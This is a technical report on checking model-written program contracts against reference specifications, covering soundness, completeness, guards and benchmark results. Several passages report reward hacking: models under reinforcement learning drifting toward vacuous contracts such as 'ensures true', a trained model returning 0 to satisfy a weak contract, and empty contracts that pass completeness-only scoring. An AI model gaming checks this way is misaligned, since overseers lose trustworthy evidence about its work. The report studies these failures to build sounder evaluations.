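# Soundness and completeness when generated specifications are checked against reference specifications

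## Contracts, reference specifications and the four implications between them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires on every possible input. A tool called a verifier checks the proof. Language models increasingly write the specification, which must be in a notation precise enough for the verifier to use. A model can write a specification so loose that nearly any program passes, or so tight that correct programs fail (in the worst case, every program fails). If a trusted specification for the same task exists, one way to catch these errors is to check whether either specification logically implies the other. The two directions of this check are called soundness and completeness, and one can miss a fault that the other catches.

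### Contracts

The specifications at issue are contracts, each with a precondition, which states what the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy for those inputs. The standard notation comes from Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which uses P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before a program Q starts, then R will be true when it finishes. Later authors usually write {P} C {Q}, with C for the program, and call this a Hoare triple. Below, P is always a precondition and Q always a postcondition. A program C satisfies, or meets, the contract (P, Q) when the triple holds, so that on any input satisfying P it returns an output satisfying Q.

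On inputs outside P, the program may return garbage or crash and still meet the contract. Hoare's triple constrains the result only if the program terminates, so a program that loops forever meets every contract. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, also proves termination, except in loops that the programmer specially marks. From here on, meeting a contract includes terminating on every input in P.

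In Dafny, the keyword `requires` introduces a method's precondition and `ensures` introduces its postcondition. The caller must make the precondition true, so the method's author can assume it and must guarantee the postcondition. The language's introductory guide has a method called Abs, meant to compute an absolute value, whose only postcondition at first is that the result is at least zero. A body that always returns 0 passes verification. The guide advises treating a contract as standing for any conceivable method that satisfies it, and adding postconditions until only the intended behaviour remains.

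### What a passing proof establishes

A verifier takes a program and a contract as input, but not the English requirement from which the contract was derived. A successful proof therefore shows that the code meets the contract, but not that the contract matches the requirement. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of sorting a list. If the postcondition requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it. Their collection of Dafny contracts includes 182 that disagree with the English requirement, and Dafny verifies all 182. The benchmark behind the collection required this by design, so the figure does not estimate how often verification misses a bad contract in practice. It does show that mismatched contracts that still verify are easy to construct.

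*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Java specifications, gives something closer to a natural rate of empty contracts. The researchers ran six language models under eleven prompt set-ups, along with two older rule-based tools, and collected 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases the output was the original method with no annotations, which gives the verifier nothing to reject. The share without a postcondition depended heavily on the prompts, and was about a third under two families of prompts and 2.6% under the other. So empty contracts are avoidable, but acceptance by the verifier does not rule them out. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), a specification that verifies its own reference implementation "has established almost nothing".

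Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it shifts a model toward whichever of its sampled outputs score well. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts, an accurate contract may earn nothing, because its proof may need extra annotations such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop), and the verifier may fail to complete it. The contract `ensures true`, which every output satisfies, always earns the full score. The scoring rule itself therefore rewards easy contracts, and Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) observed a model shifting toward them in *Re:Form*. A related failure appears when people supply the contracts and the model writes only the code. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) found that a trained model wrote code that returned 0 where the given contract required only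 a non-negative result.

### A reference for finding the largest element

A reference specification is a trusted contract for the task, usually written by a person. We write it as (P_ref, Q_ref), and the model's contract, the generated specification, as (P_gen, Q_gen). References exist for a set of practice tasks. Researchers use them mostly to grade a model or to reward it during training, in the hope that it will then write good contracts for tasks that have no reference.

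One small task will serve throughout. IndexOfMax takes an array of integers `a` and returns an index `i` at which the largest element stands. Its reference, in Dafny, is this:

```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
```

The contract for finding the index of an array's largest element requires that the array not be empty. The result must be a valid index (counting from zero), and no element may exceed the one at that index. The task is a stock exercise that Dafny's guide gives to beginners. Marché's solution to the first challenge of a 2011 verification contest, in *FoVeOOS'11 Competition*, uses nearly the same contract.

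On the array [3,7,7], the reference allows two answers, the indices 1 and 2, because the largest value occurs twice. A left-to-right scan that updates its answer only when it finds a strictly larger element returns 1. Marché's program keeps a marker at each end of the array and repeatedly moves one of them inward, discarding an element that is no larger than the one under the other marker. It returns 2. Both programs meet the reference, so a comparison that allowed only one answer would mark a correct program as wrong.

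The contract also needs the precondition `a.Length > 0`, because an empty array has no valid index and the contract would otherwise require an output that does not exist.

### The four implications

Comparing the two contracts means comparing their preconditions and their postconditions, each in both directions. This gives four statements. Each must hold for every array `a`, and the last two must also hold for every output `i`. The symbol ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and".

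| | Implication | In words | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | P_ref ⇒ P_gen | The generated contract admits every input that the reference admits | soundness |
| (2) | P_gen ⇒ P_ref | The reference admits every input that the generated contract admits | completeness |
| (3) | P_ref ∧ Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref | On the reference's inputs, every output that the generated contract allows is one that the reference allows | soundness |
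| (4) | P_ref ∧ Q_ref ⇒ Q_gen | On the reference's inputs, every output that the reference allows is one that the generated contract allows | completeness |

A generated specification is sound when (1) and (3) hold, and complete when (2) and (4) hold. Requiring only soundness means the generated specification must be at least as strong as the reference, which we call one-way strength. Requiring all four implications means the two specifications must be equivalent.

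Together, (1) and (3) give soundness, meaning that every program that meets the generated specification also meets the reference. Take any such program and any input that the reference admits. By (1), the generated specification also admits that input, so the program's output satisfies Q_gen, and by (3) it satisfies Q_ref. This argument uses Hoare's two "rules of consequence": a program that guarantees a result also guarantees whatever follows from it, and a program that succeeds under one precondition also succeeds under any stricter one. Completeness follows from (2) and (4) in the same way. If a program meets the reference and runs on an input that the generated specification admits, then by (2) the reference also admits that input, so the output satisfies Q_ref, and by (4) it satisfies Q_gen.

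These definitions come from Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in the proof language Lean, each with a reference specification that at least two of the researchers reviewed by hand. VERINA scores the precondition and the postcondition separately in each direction before combining them, and its evaluator uses both proof and testing to decide whether an implication holds. The comparison is much older than VERINA. Zaremski and Wing, in *Specification Matching of Software Components*, defined exact and looser kinds of match between contracts to help engineers searching software libraries decide whether a component with one contract could replace a component with another. In the theory of programming, soundness is called refinement. Meyer (2015), in *Theory of Programs*, says that one specification refines another if it accepts every input the other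 accepts and, on those inputs, yields only results the other could also yield. These two conditions are (1) and (3). Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, rebuilt the theory from elementary set theory and had a proof assistant check every theorem.

### Why preconditions run the other way

Implications (1) and (3) point in opposite directions, and people get this backwards more often than any other part. Soundness requires the generated postcondition to imply the reference postcondition, but it requires the reference precondition to imply the generated precondition.

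With the same postcondition, a contract that admits more inputs is harder to satisfy. For example, the precondition of IndexOfMax could require at least two elements instead of at least one. A program that finds the maximum of every non-empty array also works under this narrower precondition, but a program written for two or more elements might crash on [5]. A generated specification that is at least as strong as the reference must therefore admit every input the reference admits.

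We can also write the whole contract as a single statement, "if P then Q". Making Q harder to satisfy makes the statement harder to satisfy, but making P harder to satisfy makes the statement easier, because Q then has to hold in fewer cases. Every program meets a contract with `requires false`, which admits no inputs, and every program that finishes meets one with `ensures true`. A model can produce an easily met contract in either way, so neither (1) nor (3) is enough alone. A contract with `requires false` and a perfect postcondition satisfies (3), and one with a perfect precondition and `ensures true` satisfies (1).

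Ye and colleagues illustrate the two implications for preconditions with a task that removes the element at position k from an array s. The reference precondition is k < s.size. Suppose the array has five elements. If a model writes k < s.size − 1, the precondition rejects k = 4, which is a valid request to remove the last element, so (1) fails and the precondition is unsound. If the model writes k < s.size + 1, the precondition accepts k = 5, where there is no element to remove, so (2) fails and the precondition is incomplete.

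Implications (3) and (4) have P_ref on the left so that they compare outputs only on inputs the reference allows. Without P_ref, some good contracts would fail the check. Suppose a generated specification for IndexOfMax accepts every array, agrees with the reference on non-empty arrays, and requires −1 on the empty one. Any program that meets this specification also meets the reference, so the specification should count as sound. But Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref fails on the empty array with output −1, because Q_ref requires a valid index and the empty array has none. P_ref excludes the empty array, so (3) holds.

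### Two sets of programs

Ye and colleagues also make the directions easier to remember by treating a contract as the set of all programs that meet it. The stronger the contract, the smaller the set. Soundness means that the generated specification's set lies inside the reference's set, so every program that meets the generated specification also meets the reference. Completeness means that the reference's set lies inside the generated specification's set, so the generated specification rejects no correct program. When both hold, the two sets are the same.

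The reference specification for IndexOfMax accepts both the scan from the left and Marché's program. It rejects a program that always returns 0, because on [3,7,7] the element at index 0 is not the largest. A generated specification is unsound if it accepts all three programs, and incomplete if it accepts the scan but rejects Marché's program, even if the programs it accepts are all reasonable.

This report uses "soundness" and "completeness" as VERINA defines them. Some papers, including *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), swap the two terms, so comparing reported "completeness" scores requires checking how each paper defines the term.

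Together, implications (2) and (4) are a slightly stricter test of completeness than the picture, which requires only that the reference's set of programs lie inside the generated one. Implication (4) compares outputs on all the reference's inputs, including any that the generated precondition excludes, even though the generated postcondition does not affect which programs pass on those inputs. Suppose the generated precondition is "at least two elements" and the generated postcondition repeats the reference's clauses and adds, redundantly, that the array has at least two elements. Every program that meets the reference also meets this contract, so the reference's set lies inside the generated one. Yet (4) fails on [5] with output 0, which the reference allows and the generated postcondition does not. This discrepancy can arise only where the generated precondition excludes some of the reference's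 inputs, which violates (1), so it does not affect a checker that requires full equivalence.

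## What is exposed when the generated specification must imply the reference

Two faulty contracts for IndexOfMax show what soundness catches. Contract A keeps the reference's precondition but guarantees too little:

```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)   // contract A
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
```

Implication (1) holds because the two preconditions are the same. Implication (3) fails because a valid index of a non-empty array need not point at a largest element. On [3,7,7], for example, the output 0 satisfies contract A but not the reference. Contract A therefore has a weak postcondition, and a program that always returns 0 meets it. The correct left-to-right scan meets it too, so a proof against A does not distinguish the two programs.

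Testing A only on arrays like [5] or [4,4,4] would not expose the fault, because every valid index of these arrays is a right answer.

Contract B has the opposite problem. Its postcondition is the reference's, word for word, but its precondition leaves out some inputs:

```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)   // contract B
  requires a.Length >= 2
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
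```

Now (3) holds trivially and (1) fails, because the array [5] satisfies the reference's precondition but not B's. B's precondition is therefore too strong, which comparing the postconditions would not reveal. A program that starts by comparing `a[0]` with `a[1]` can meet contract B and still crash on [5].

### What an unsound contract lets through

Any program that meets a sound contract also meets the reference, because (1) ensures that the generated contract covers every input the reference allows, and (3) ensures that the resulting outputs satisfy the reference. Contract B fails (1) because [5] satisfies the reference's precondition but not B's, so B guarantees nothing for that input, not even that the program finishes. Contract A fails (3) because it requires only a valid index, which need not be the index of a largest element.

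The converse is nearly true. If some program meets the generated contract and (1) or (3) has a counterexample, we can change what the program does on that one input so that it still meets the generated contract but no longer meets the reference. If (3) fails there, the changed program returns the bad output, and if (1) fails there, it loops forever. So a counterexample to soundness always corresponds to a wrong program that the generated contract would accept, unless no program can meet that contract. A contract with `ensures false`, for example, satisfies (3) only because it allows no outputs.

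### Which precondition to assume

Implication (3) compares the postconditions only on inputs that satisfy P_ref. An assumption used this way is called a guard. P_gen might look like the more natural guard, since the generated postcondition is only a promise about inputs that P_gen admits. That would give a different check:

(3′) P_gen ∧ Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref

The trouble is that the model writes P_gen. If it writes `requires false`, the left side of (3′) is never true, so (3′) holds whatever the postcondition is, including `ensures true`. The same trick works with a precondition that looks less suspicious:

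```
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[0]
  ensures i == 0
```

This contract accepts only arrays whose first element is a maximum. For those arrays, 0 is a correct output, so (3′) holds. But (3) fails, because the array [3,7,7] with output 0 is a counterexample, as it was for contract A.

Both of these contracts fail (1), so a checker that also requires (1) would still reject them. Once (1) holds, P_gen admits at least as many inputs as P_ref, and (3′) is the stricter of the two checks. A checker that requires both (1) and (3′) never certifies a wrong program, but it rejects some good contracts, such as the one that accepts every array and requires −1 on the empty array.

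False passes appear when a checker scores the postcondition by itself or gives partial credit for it. Ye and colleagues, who score the two conditions separately, use P_ref as the guard. Yan and colleagues, whose training reward is based on (1) and (3), also use this guard. With P_ref as the guard, the model's precondition cannot change the verdict on its postcondition.

### A contract stronger than the reference

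Contract C keeps every clause of the reference and adds one more:

```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)   // contract C
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] < a[i]
```

The last line requires every earlier element to be strictly smaller, so `i` must be the first index of the largest value. For [3,7,7], the only answer allowed is 1. Contract C is sound because it has the same precondition as the reference and its postcondition includes all of the reference's.

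The extra clause is harmless when C is used to certify code. The left-to-right scan meets C and therefore meets the reference. Marché's program is correct but returns 2 on this array, so it does not meet C, which is why C fails the opposite check. A verifier using C may reject a correct program but will not accept a wrong one. Someone who only wants assurance about a program that has already passed also learns how it breaks ties.

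### Require no more, guarantee no less

Soundness is a newer name for the old rule that a replacement must not require more than the original or guarantee less. Programmers need some version of this rule when they want to swap one component for another, and the versions differ mainly in their guards.

One version comes from work on deriving programs from specifications in small, provable steps. In *On the Refinement Calculus*, Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) write [pre, post] for code not yet written and treat it as a program. They credit Ralph-Johan Back with first adding specifications to a programming language in this way. In their definition, Q refines P when "every specification satisfied by P is satisfied by Q also". Two of their laws, which let a developer weaken a precondition or strengthen a postcondition, correspond to the two halves of soundness. In a note, they derive a more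 generous postcondition law, under which the new postcondition has to imply the old one only where the original precondition held. The University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws* include the same form under the name "Strengthen Relation".

These laws explain where the two possible guards come from. Getting from the reference to the generated contract takes both laws, and the order matters:

- Strengthen the postcondition, then weaken the precondition: [P_ref, Q_ref] becomes [P_ref, Q_gen] and then [P_gen, Q_gen]. The change of postcondition happens while P_ref is still in force, so it needs (3).
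- Weaken the precondition, then strengthen the postcondition: [P_ref, Q_ref] becomes [P_gen, Q_ref] and then [P_gen, Q_gen]. By the time the postcondition changes, P_gen is in force, so the change needs (3′).

For the contract that requires −1 on the empty array, weakening the precondition first produces an intermediate contract that requires a valid index into an empty array, which no program can return. The derivation cannot continue, even though a program can satisfy the final contract. Strengthening the postcondition first avoids the problem.

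Another version comes from object-oriented programming, in which a program that expects an object of a general type (a supertype) may receive one of a more specialised type (a subtype). In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Liskov and Wing require that any property provable about supertype objects also hold for subtype objects. Their example is a bag, whose `get` method removes an arbitrary element, and a stack, whose `pop` method removes the most recent one. `get` is allowed to do what `pop` does, so a stack can stand in for a bag, but not the reverse. Contract C is related to the reference in the same way, since it picks one of the answers that the reference leaves open.

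For each method, their rule is that the supertype's precondition implies the subtype's, and that the subtype's postcondition implies the supertype's, with no guard. They also give an alternative definition, in which the two preconditions must be equal. The reason is a window object whose `move` method accepts only vectors pointing north-east. A user could prove from this contract that the window never moves any other way. Now suppose a subtype's `move` accepts every direction. It requires less and guarantees as much, so it passes the usual rule. But another part of the program, which knows the object by its subtype, can move it south-west, and what the user proved is no longer true. (Their main definition deals with this differently. The specifier must write such long-run properties down, users may rely only on the written ones, and every subtype must preserve them.)

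IndexOfMax changes no data, so accepting extra inputs cannot cause this problem. For methods that change shared data, checking only (1) and (3) would miss the problem, which is a reason to check (2) as well.

Zaremski and Wing give the fullest catalogue, for comparing an engineer's query with the contracts of components in a software library. Their "plug-in match" has no guard, which makes it too strict for some obvious cases. For example, a query might ask for a function that takes a non-empty container and returns one with one element fewer. A stack's `pop` does this, but the proof fails on the empty stack, where "everything except the last element" has no meaning. They therefore added a "guarded plug-in match", which uses the library component's own precondition as the guard because they expected the proof to need it. Replacing the component's contract with the generated one gives (3′).

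That choice was reasonable for Zaremski and Wing, who paired it with (1) and were not scoring the people who wrote the library on whether their components matched. They also define a "guarded postmatch", which drops the precondition comparison because a caller can add a check before the call. An engineer browsing a library might well want that, but if guarded postmatch were used on contracts from a model in training, it would accept `requires false` with any postcondition.

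They also describe a subtyping rule that Krishna Dhara and Gary Leavens published in 1996, and this one is logically equivalent to soundness. It requires (1), and it requires "P_gen ⇒ Q_gen" to imply "P_ref ⇒ Q_ref". On any input that the reference admits, (1) makes both preconditions true, so the second requirement reduces to Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref. On every other input, "P_ref ⇒ Q_ref" is automatically true, so the second requirement holds. Given (1), the second requirement is therefore equivalent to (3).

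The table applies these rules to three contracts: contract C, the contract that requires −1 on the empty array, and the empty contract with `requires false` and `ensures true`.

| Rule | Precondition check | Postcondition check | Contract C | −1 on the empty array | Empty contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pre/post match | P_ref ⇔ P_gen | Q_gen ⇔ Q_ref | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Plug-in match, and the main method rule of Liskov and Wing | P_ref ⇒ P_gen | Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref | accepts | rejects | rejects |
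| Guarded plug-in match | P_ref ⇒ P_gen | P_gen ∧ Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Guarded postmatch | none | P_gen ∧ Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Soundness, and the rule of Dhara and Leavens | P_ref ⇒ P_gen | P_ref ∧ Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Only the last rule accepts both of the good contracts and rejects the empty one.

### What comparison adds to checking the code directly

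A checker that has the reference can certify a single program without the model's specification, by having the verifier prove the program directly against the reference. VERINA's end-to-end task works this way. The model writes both code and a specification, but it must prove its code against the reference. Ye and colleagues chose this rule because a model could otherwise write code and a specification that are the same by definition, which would make the proof trivial.

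Direct verification does not check the generated contract, though. If a model writes the left-to-right scan and pairs it with contract A, the scan passes against the reference and the weak contract goes unnoticed. This matters when other code calls the method, because a verifier checks the call against the method's contract, not its body. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a method returns the largest element of an array, but its contract guarantees only that the result is no smaller than any element. When checking code that calls this method, the verifier cannot prove that the result is in the array, even though it always is.

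The same thing happens with IndexOfMax. Suppose a program uses it to find the highest bid in an auction and must prove that no other bid is higher. Under contract A, that proof is impossible even if the implementation is correct. Under contract B, the verifier rejects the call unless the caller proves there are at least two bids. Under a sound contract, the caller can make every call the reference permits and prove everything about the result that it could prove from the reference.

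The comparison also covers programs that have not been written yet. Once someone has shown that a contract is sound, any later rewrite of the code that is proved to meet the contract also meets the reference, without a separate proof.

Comparing the two specifications also involves no program, so it needs no loop invariants. Tan points out that a failed proof of the code against the reference may mean only that the invariants were too weak. In VERINA's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 produced both correct code and a correct specification on 41.2% of tasks. When models also had to prove the code against the reference, the best score was 3.2%. This gap exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because VERINA falls back on testing to judge code and specifications but accepts only a finished proof for the proving task. Even so, grading by direct proof alone would have given those models almost no credit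 for the good specifications they wrote.

Comparing contracts can also be hard. Zaremski and Wing checked eleven basic matches with the Larch Prover, a proof assistant, and seven needed a person to guide the proof or supply extra lemmas.

The comparison also cannot replace a proof about the code. A model could submit contract C, which is sound, with a program that always returns 0. The contract would pass the comparison, and only an attempt to verify the program would show that it does not meet the contract.

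## What is exposed when the reference must imply the generated specification

Contract C, which requires the first index of the largest value, is sound but not complete. It has the same precondition as the reference, so (2) holds. But (4) fails because, for input [3,7,7], the reference allows output 2 and contract C forbids it. Contract C's postcondition is therefore too strong, which is why it rejects Marché's program.

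An over-wide precondition breaks (2) instead. The contract that accepts every array and requires −1 on the empty one is sound, but the reference excludes the empty array, so (2) fails there. A scan that begins by reading `a[0]` crashes on an empty array, so it meets the reference and fails this contract. (An over-wide precondition can also make a contract impossible to meet.)

A counterexample to completeness nearly always yields a correct program that the contract rejects. To construct one, we take any program that meets the reference and change what it does on that input. If (2) fails there, we make the program loop forever, which the reference permits. If (4) fails there, we make it return the output that only the reference allows. This second change doesn't cause the contract to reject the program if the generated precondition excludes the input.

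Models make both mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 Dafny programs with comments and tests but no contracts, then compared the resulting contracts by hand with expert ones. They judged 106 logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had an over-strong postcondition and three had over-wide preconditions, so all four were sound and incomplete. The over-strong postcondition was for a linear search. The comment specified any index where a value occurs, but the code scans from the left and always returns the first. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 added a clause requiring the first index, which is almost exactly the fault in contract C.

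No weak postconditions remained among the 110, probably because the tests had already removed them. Dafny checks the tests against the contract, not the code, so a contract that guarantees too little fails them. To catch contracts that guarantee too much, Faria and colleagues added assertions that Dafny should not be able to prove. A search of [3,2,1,3] for the value 3 may return 0 or 3, so if Dafny can prove that the answer is 0, the contract is too strong. With these extra tests as feedback, Claude corrected all four contracts.

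### Why an empty contract is always complete

Contracts A and B fail soundness but pass completeness. Contract A only drops one of the reference's postconditions, so every output that satisfies the reference also satisfies A. Contract B only narrows the precondition, so the reference allows every input that B allows.

Starting from a complete contract, one can delete postconditions or add preconditions indefinitely and it will stay complete. The end of that road is this:

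```
  requires false
  ensures true
```

Implication (2) holds because no input satisfies `false`, and (4) holds because every output satisfies `true`. Neither step depends on the reference, so this contract is complete against every reference for every task. A model rewarded for completeness alone could submit it each time without reading the task. (Using `ensures true` with no precondition is not quite as safe. It requires the program to finish on the empty array, which the reference does not, so (2) fails.)

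Example-based evaluations have a similar weakness if they check only that a contract accepts correct examples, because a contract that accepts everything passes. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) therefore adds wrong examples, and fails a contract if a language model can formally prove that the contract accepts one of them.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured how much such tests matter. They asked models to write contracts in the notation of Verus, a Rust verifier, for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Some tests checked that a contract accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and others checked that it rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all the tests of the first kind on 77% of problems, but all the tests of both kinds on only 58%. The share fell from 82% to 78%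 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 59% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When rejecting correct programs does harm

An incomplete contract does harm when it is used to judge other people's programs. If a contest used contract C to mark entries for IndexOfMax, Marché's program would fail, and its author would look for a bug that does not exist. Contract C would also block a later rewrite of the code as a parallel search that returns whichever maximum it finds first, even though the reference allows it.

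Agarwal and colleagues found both kinds of incompleteness in their models' contracts. On one problem, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition, using unions of intervals, that rejected valid answers. Opus wrote a simpler, correct one. Other contracts left out assumptions about the input, such as the problem statement's guarantee that a solution exists. A correct program may rely on that guarantee, and its proof can then fail because the verifier must consider inputs that will never occur.

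### Checking a contract against a known correct program

We can test completeness without a reference specification if we have a program K that we trust. If K violates the generated contract on an input that the contract admits, the contract rejects a correct program and is incomplete.

This is implication (4) with the reference postcondition Q_ref replaced by the statement "the output is K's output". It requires the output of the program K to satisfy Q_gen on every valid input. A verifier checks this, at least for inputs that P_gen admits, when it tries to prove K against the contract. Implication (2) still needs a separate statement of which inputs are valid, because K may run without error on inputs that nobody meant it to handle.

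A successful proof establishes something weaker than completeness, because K is only one of the correct programs. For example, the left-to-right scan meets contract C, and only a program that breaks ties differently, such as Marché's, exposes the fault.

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, use this method to grade contracts for Python functions. In their task, called NL2Contract, a model sees a function's name, parameters and description, but not its body. The graders have a correct program, f, and a precondition that defines the valid inputs. They set three conditions:

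- **S1:** every input that the generated precondition admits is valid.
- **S2:** on every valid input that the generated precondition admits, f's output satisfies the generated postcondition.
- **C:** every program whose output differs from f's on some valid input violates the contract on some input.

S1 is implication (2). S2 is (4) with f as the reference, limited to inputs the generated precondition allows. Condition C (unrelated to contract C) corresponds to soundness because it requires the contract to reject every wrong program. Richter and Wehrheim check S1 and S2 together by adding the reference precondition to the generated postcondition and using a verifier to look for an input on which f violates the combination.

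The main example is task 59 of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The function should return the largest prime factor of n, and its author assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime. Given an earlier prompt for postconditions only, *nl2postcond*, a model generated the condition that the result must divide n and have no divisor between 2 and its own square root. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python program violates its assertions, then reported a bug at n = 1 in the correct program. This was a false alarm because the function was not meant to handle 1. The contract had no precondition to exclude that input, so S1 failed. Ordinary tests missed the fault because they used only valid inputs.

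This postcondition is also weak because it omits the word "largest", so a program that returns 1 for every n satisfies it. One contract can fail in both directions at once, and repairing the precondition here would not fix the postcondition.

### What Richter and Wehrheim found

Each of three models generated ten contracts for each of 164 HumanEval problems under both prompts. A contract passed if CrossHair found no violation of S1 or S2 within 60 seconds. The pass rates may therefore be too high, since failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

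Condition C covers every possible wrong program, so nobody can check it directly. Richter and Wehrheim approximated it with between 4 and 233 incorrect solutions per problem, written by an earlier version of ChatGPT. Each buggy variant's output differs from f's on at least one valid input. A contract passed only if CrossHair could use it to find a violation in every variant.

| Model | Prompt asks for | Passes ordinary tests | Passes S1 and S2 | Also exposes every buggy variant |
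|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | postcondition | 86.6% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | full contract | 89.0% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | postcondition | 75.9% | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | full contract | 80.5% | 72.8% | 25.2% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | postcondition | 59.1% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | full contract | 73.6% | 66.7% | 12.9% |

Most of the gap in the S1 and S2 column came from asking for a precondition. Between 76% and 82% of the postcondition-only answers admitted invalid inputs, compared with 10% to 12% of the full contracts. When Richter and Wehrheim supplied the correct precondition to both groups, the gap shrank to about ten percentage points. Answers to the first prompt therefore scored low partly because it didn't ask for a precondition.

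The last column shows how much a completeness check misses. GPT-5's full contracts passed S1 and S2 four times in five, but only 29.9% also exposed every buggy variant. Part of that drop occurs because CrossHair has to find the revealing input by itself. When the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger each bug, the share rose to 39.5%, so most of the drop remained.

False alarms also make real bugs harder to find. In a second experiment, on 31 bugs from Python exercises, CrossHair could find 19 with human-written contracts. It found 14 with the full contracts from each model, and only 3 to 5 with postconditions alone. One program converts a time of day into the angles of a clock's hands, and goes wrong from noon onwards. Given only the postcondition that angles lie between 0 and 360 degrees, CrossHair reported a failure at −1 hours, −1 minutes and −1 seconds. With a precondition requiring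 a valid time, it reported the real bug, at 12:00:00.

### Why papers swap the two names

Richter and Wehrheim call S1 and S2 "soundness" and condition C "completeness", which reverses VERINA's usage. Both usages come from logic, where a sound method gives no wrong answers and a complete method misses no right ones, but they differ on what counts as an answer.

Ye and colleagues treat a contract as a filter on programs. Soundness concerns which programs it accepts, so a sound contract accepts no incorrect program. Richter and Wehrheim treat a contract as a claim about code, which a verifier uses to raise alarms. Soundness then concerns the alarms, so with a sound contract the verifier raises none on correct code. Huang and colleagues also start from the code, and call a contract sound if it is true of everything the program does.

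Papers that share a viewpoint can still use the names differently. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming contest problems, defines soundness and completeness by which programs satisfy the specification, as VERINA does, but it calls soundness what VERINA calls completeness, and vice versa.

Two other papers divide the four implications differently. Agarwal and colleagues call a contract sound when it excludes invalid inputs and outputs, which agrees with VERINA about postconditions but not about preconditions. Misu and colleagues form the same two groups, but they call Agarwal and colleagues' "soundness" group "completeness" and the other group "correctness".

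| | (1) admits every valid input | (2) admits only valid inputs | (3) allows only correct outputs | (4) allows every correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | sound | complete | sound | complete |
| Richter and Wehrheim, Huang and colleagues, *VeriContest* | complete | sound | complete | sound |
| Agarwal and colleagues | complete | sound | sound | complete |
| Misu and colleagues | correct | complete | complete | correct |

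The table shows only which name goes with which direction. The papers compare contracts with different things, and Huang and colleagues call an output "correct" if it is the one that the given program returns.

### What a program gets wrong as a reference

That last difference matters when a task has several right answers. Condition C counts a program as buggy if its output differs from f's on any valid input. Suppose f is the left-to-right scan for IndexOfMax. Marché's program breaks the tie in [3,7,7] differently, so it counts as buggy. The reference specification accepts that program, so it fails condition C. Contract C is over-strong, but it passes all three conditions because it allows only the scan's answer.

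SpecRL, which Huang and colleagues developed to train models to write contracts for existing code, has the same problem. It uses only deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input, and builds negative tests by changing that output. For the scan, one such test could pair the array [3,7,7] with output 2, and a contract would then earn credit for rejecting a correct answer.

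Preconditions can also be penalized. Huang and colleagues give the example of a method that finds an array's maximum and happens to return −1 on an empty array, so they count `requires a.Length > 0` as too strong. It is unclear from the code whether anyone wanted the −1 or whether callers were never supposed to pass an empty array. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their measure as relative to the program because they do not try to infer intent that is absent from the code.

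Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem with outputs by using Codeforces's own checker to decide whether an output is valid. If the checker accepts two different outputs, a good contract must accept both.

A reference program may also be wrong. Richter and Wehrheim came across one that approximates square roots and whose description asks for precision up to a given tolerance. The models wrote contracts that required the error in the squared result to be less than the tolerance. CrossHair found that for the square root of 2 with a tolerance of 0.25, the program returned 1.5, whose square is off by exactly 0.25. This counted against the contracts, although the program or its description was at fault.

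More harm is possible when the model sees the program while writing the contract. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs, all written by people for programming contests. They used three models and the C verifier Frama-C.

Even when programs are correct, the contracts that verify most easily may not be the best. One task asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of order n, and the code computes 2n(n−1)+1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the written requirement, it defined the number step by step, as the requirement does, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula. But the first contract is less faithful to the requirement because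 it allows n = 0, for which the requirement defines no rhombus. Across the correct programs, 22.7% of contracts written from code alone verified, compared with 18.5% when the model also had the requirement. A failed proof is therefore poor evidence that a contract is incomplete unless the verifier also finds a counterexample.

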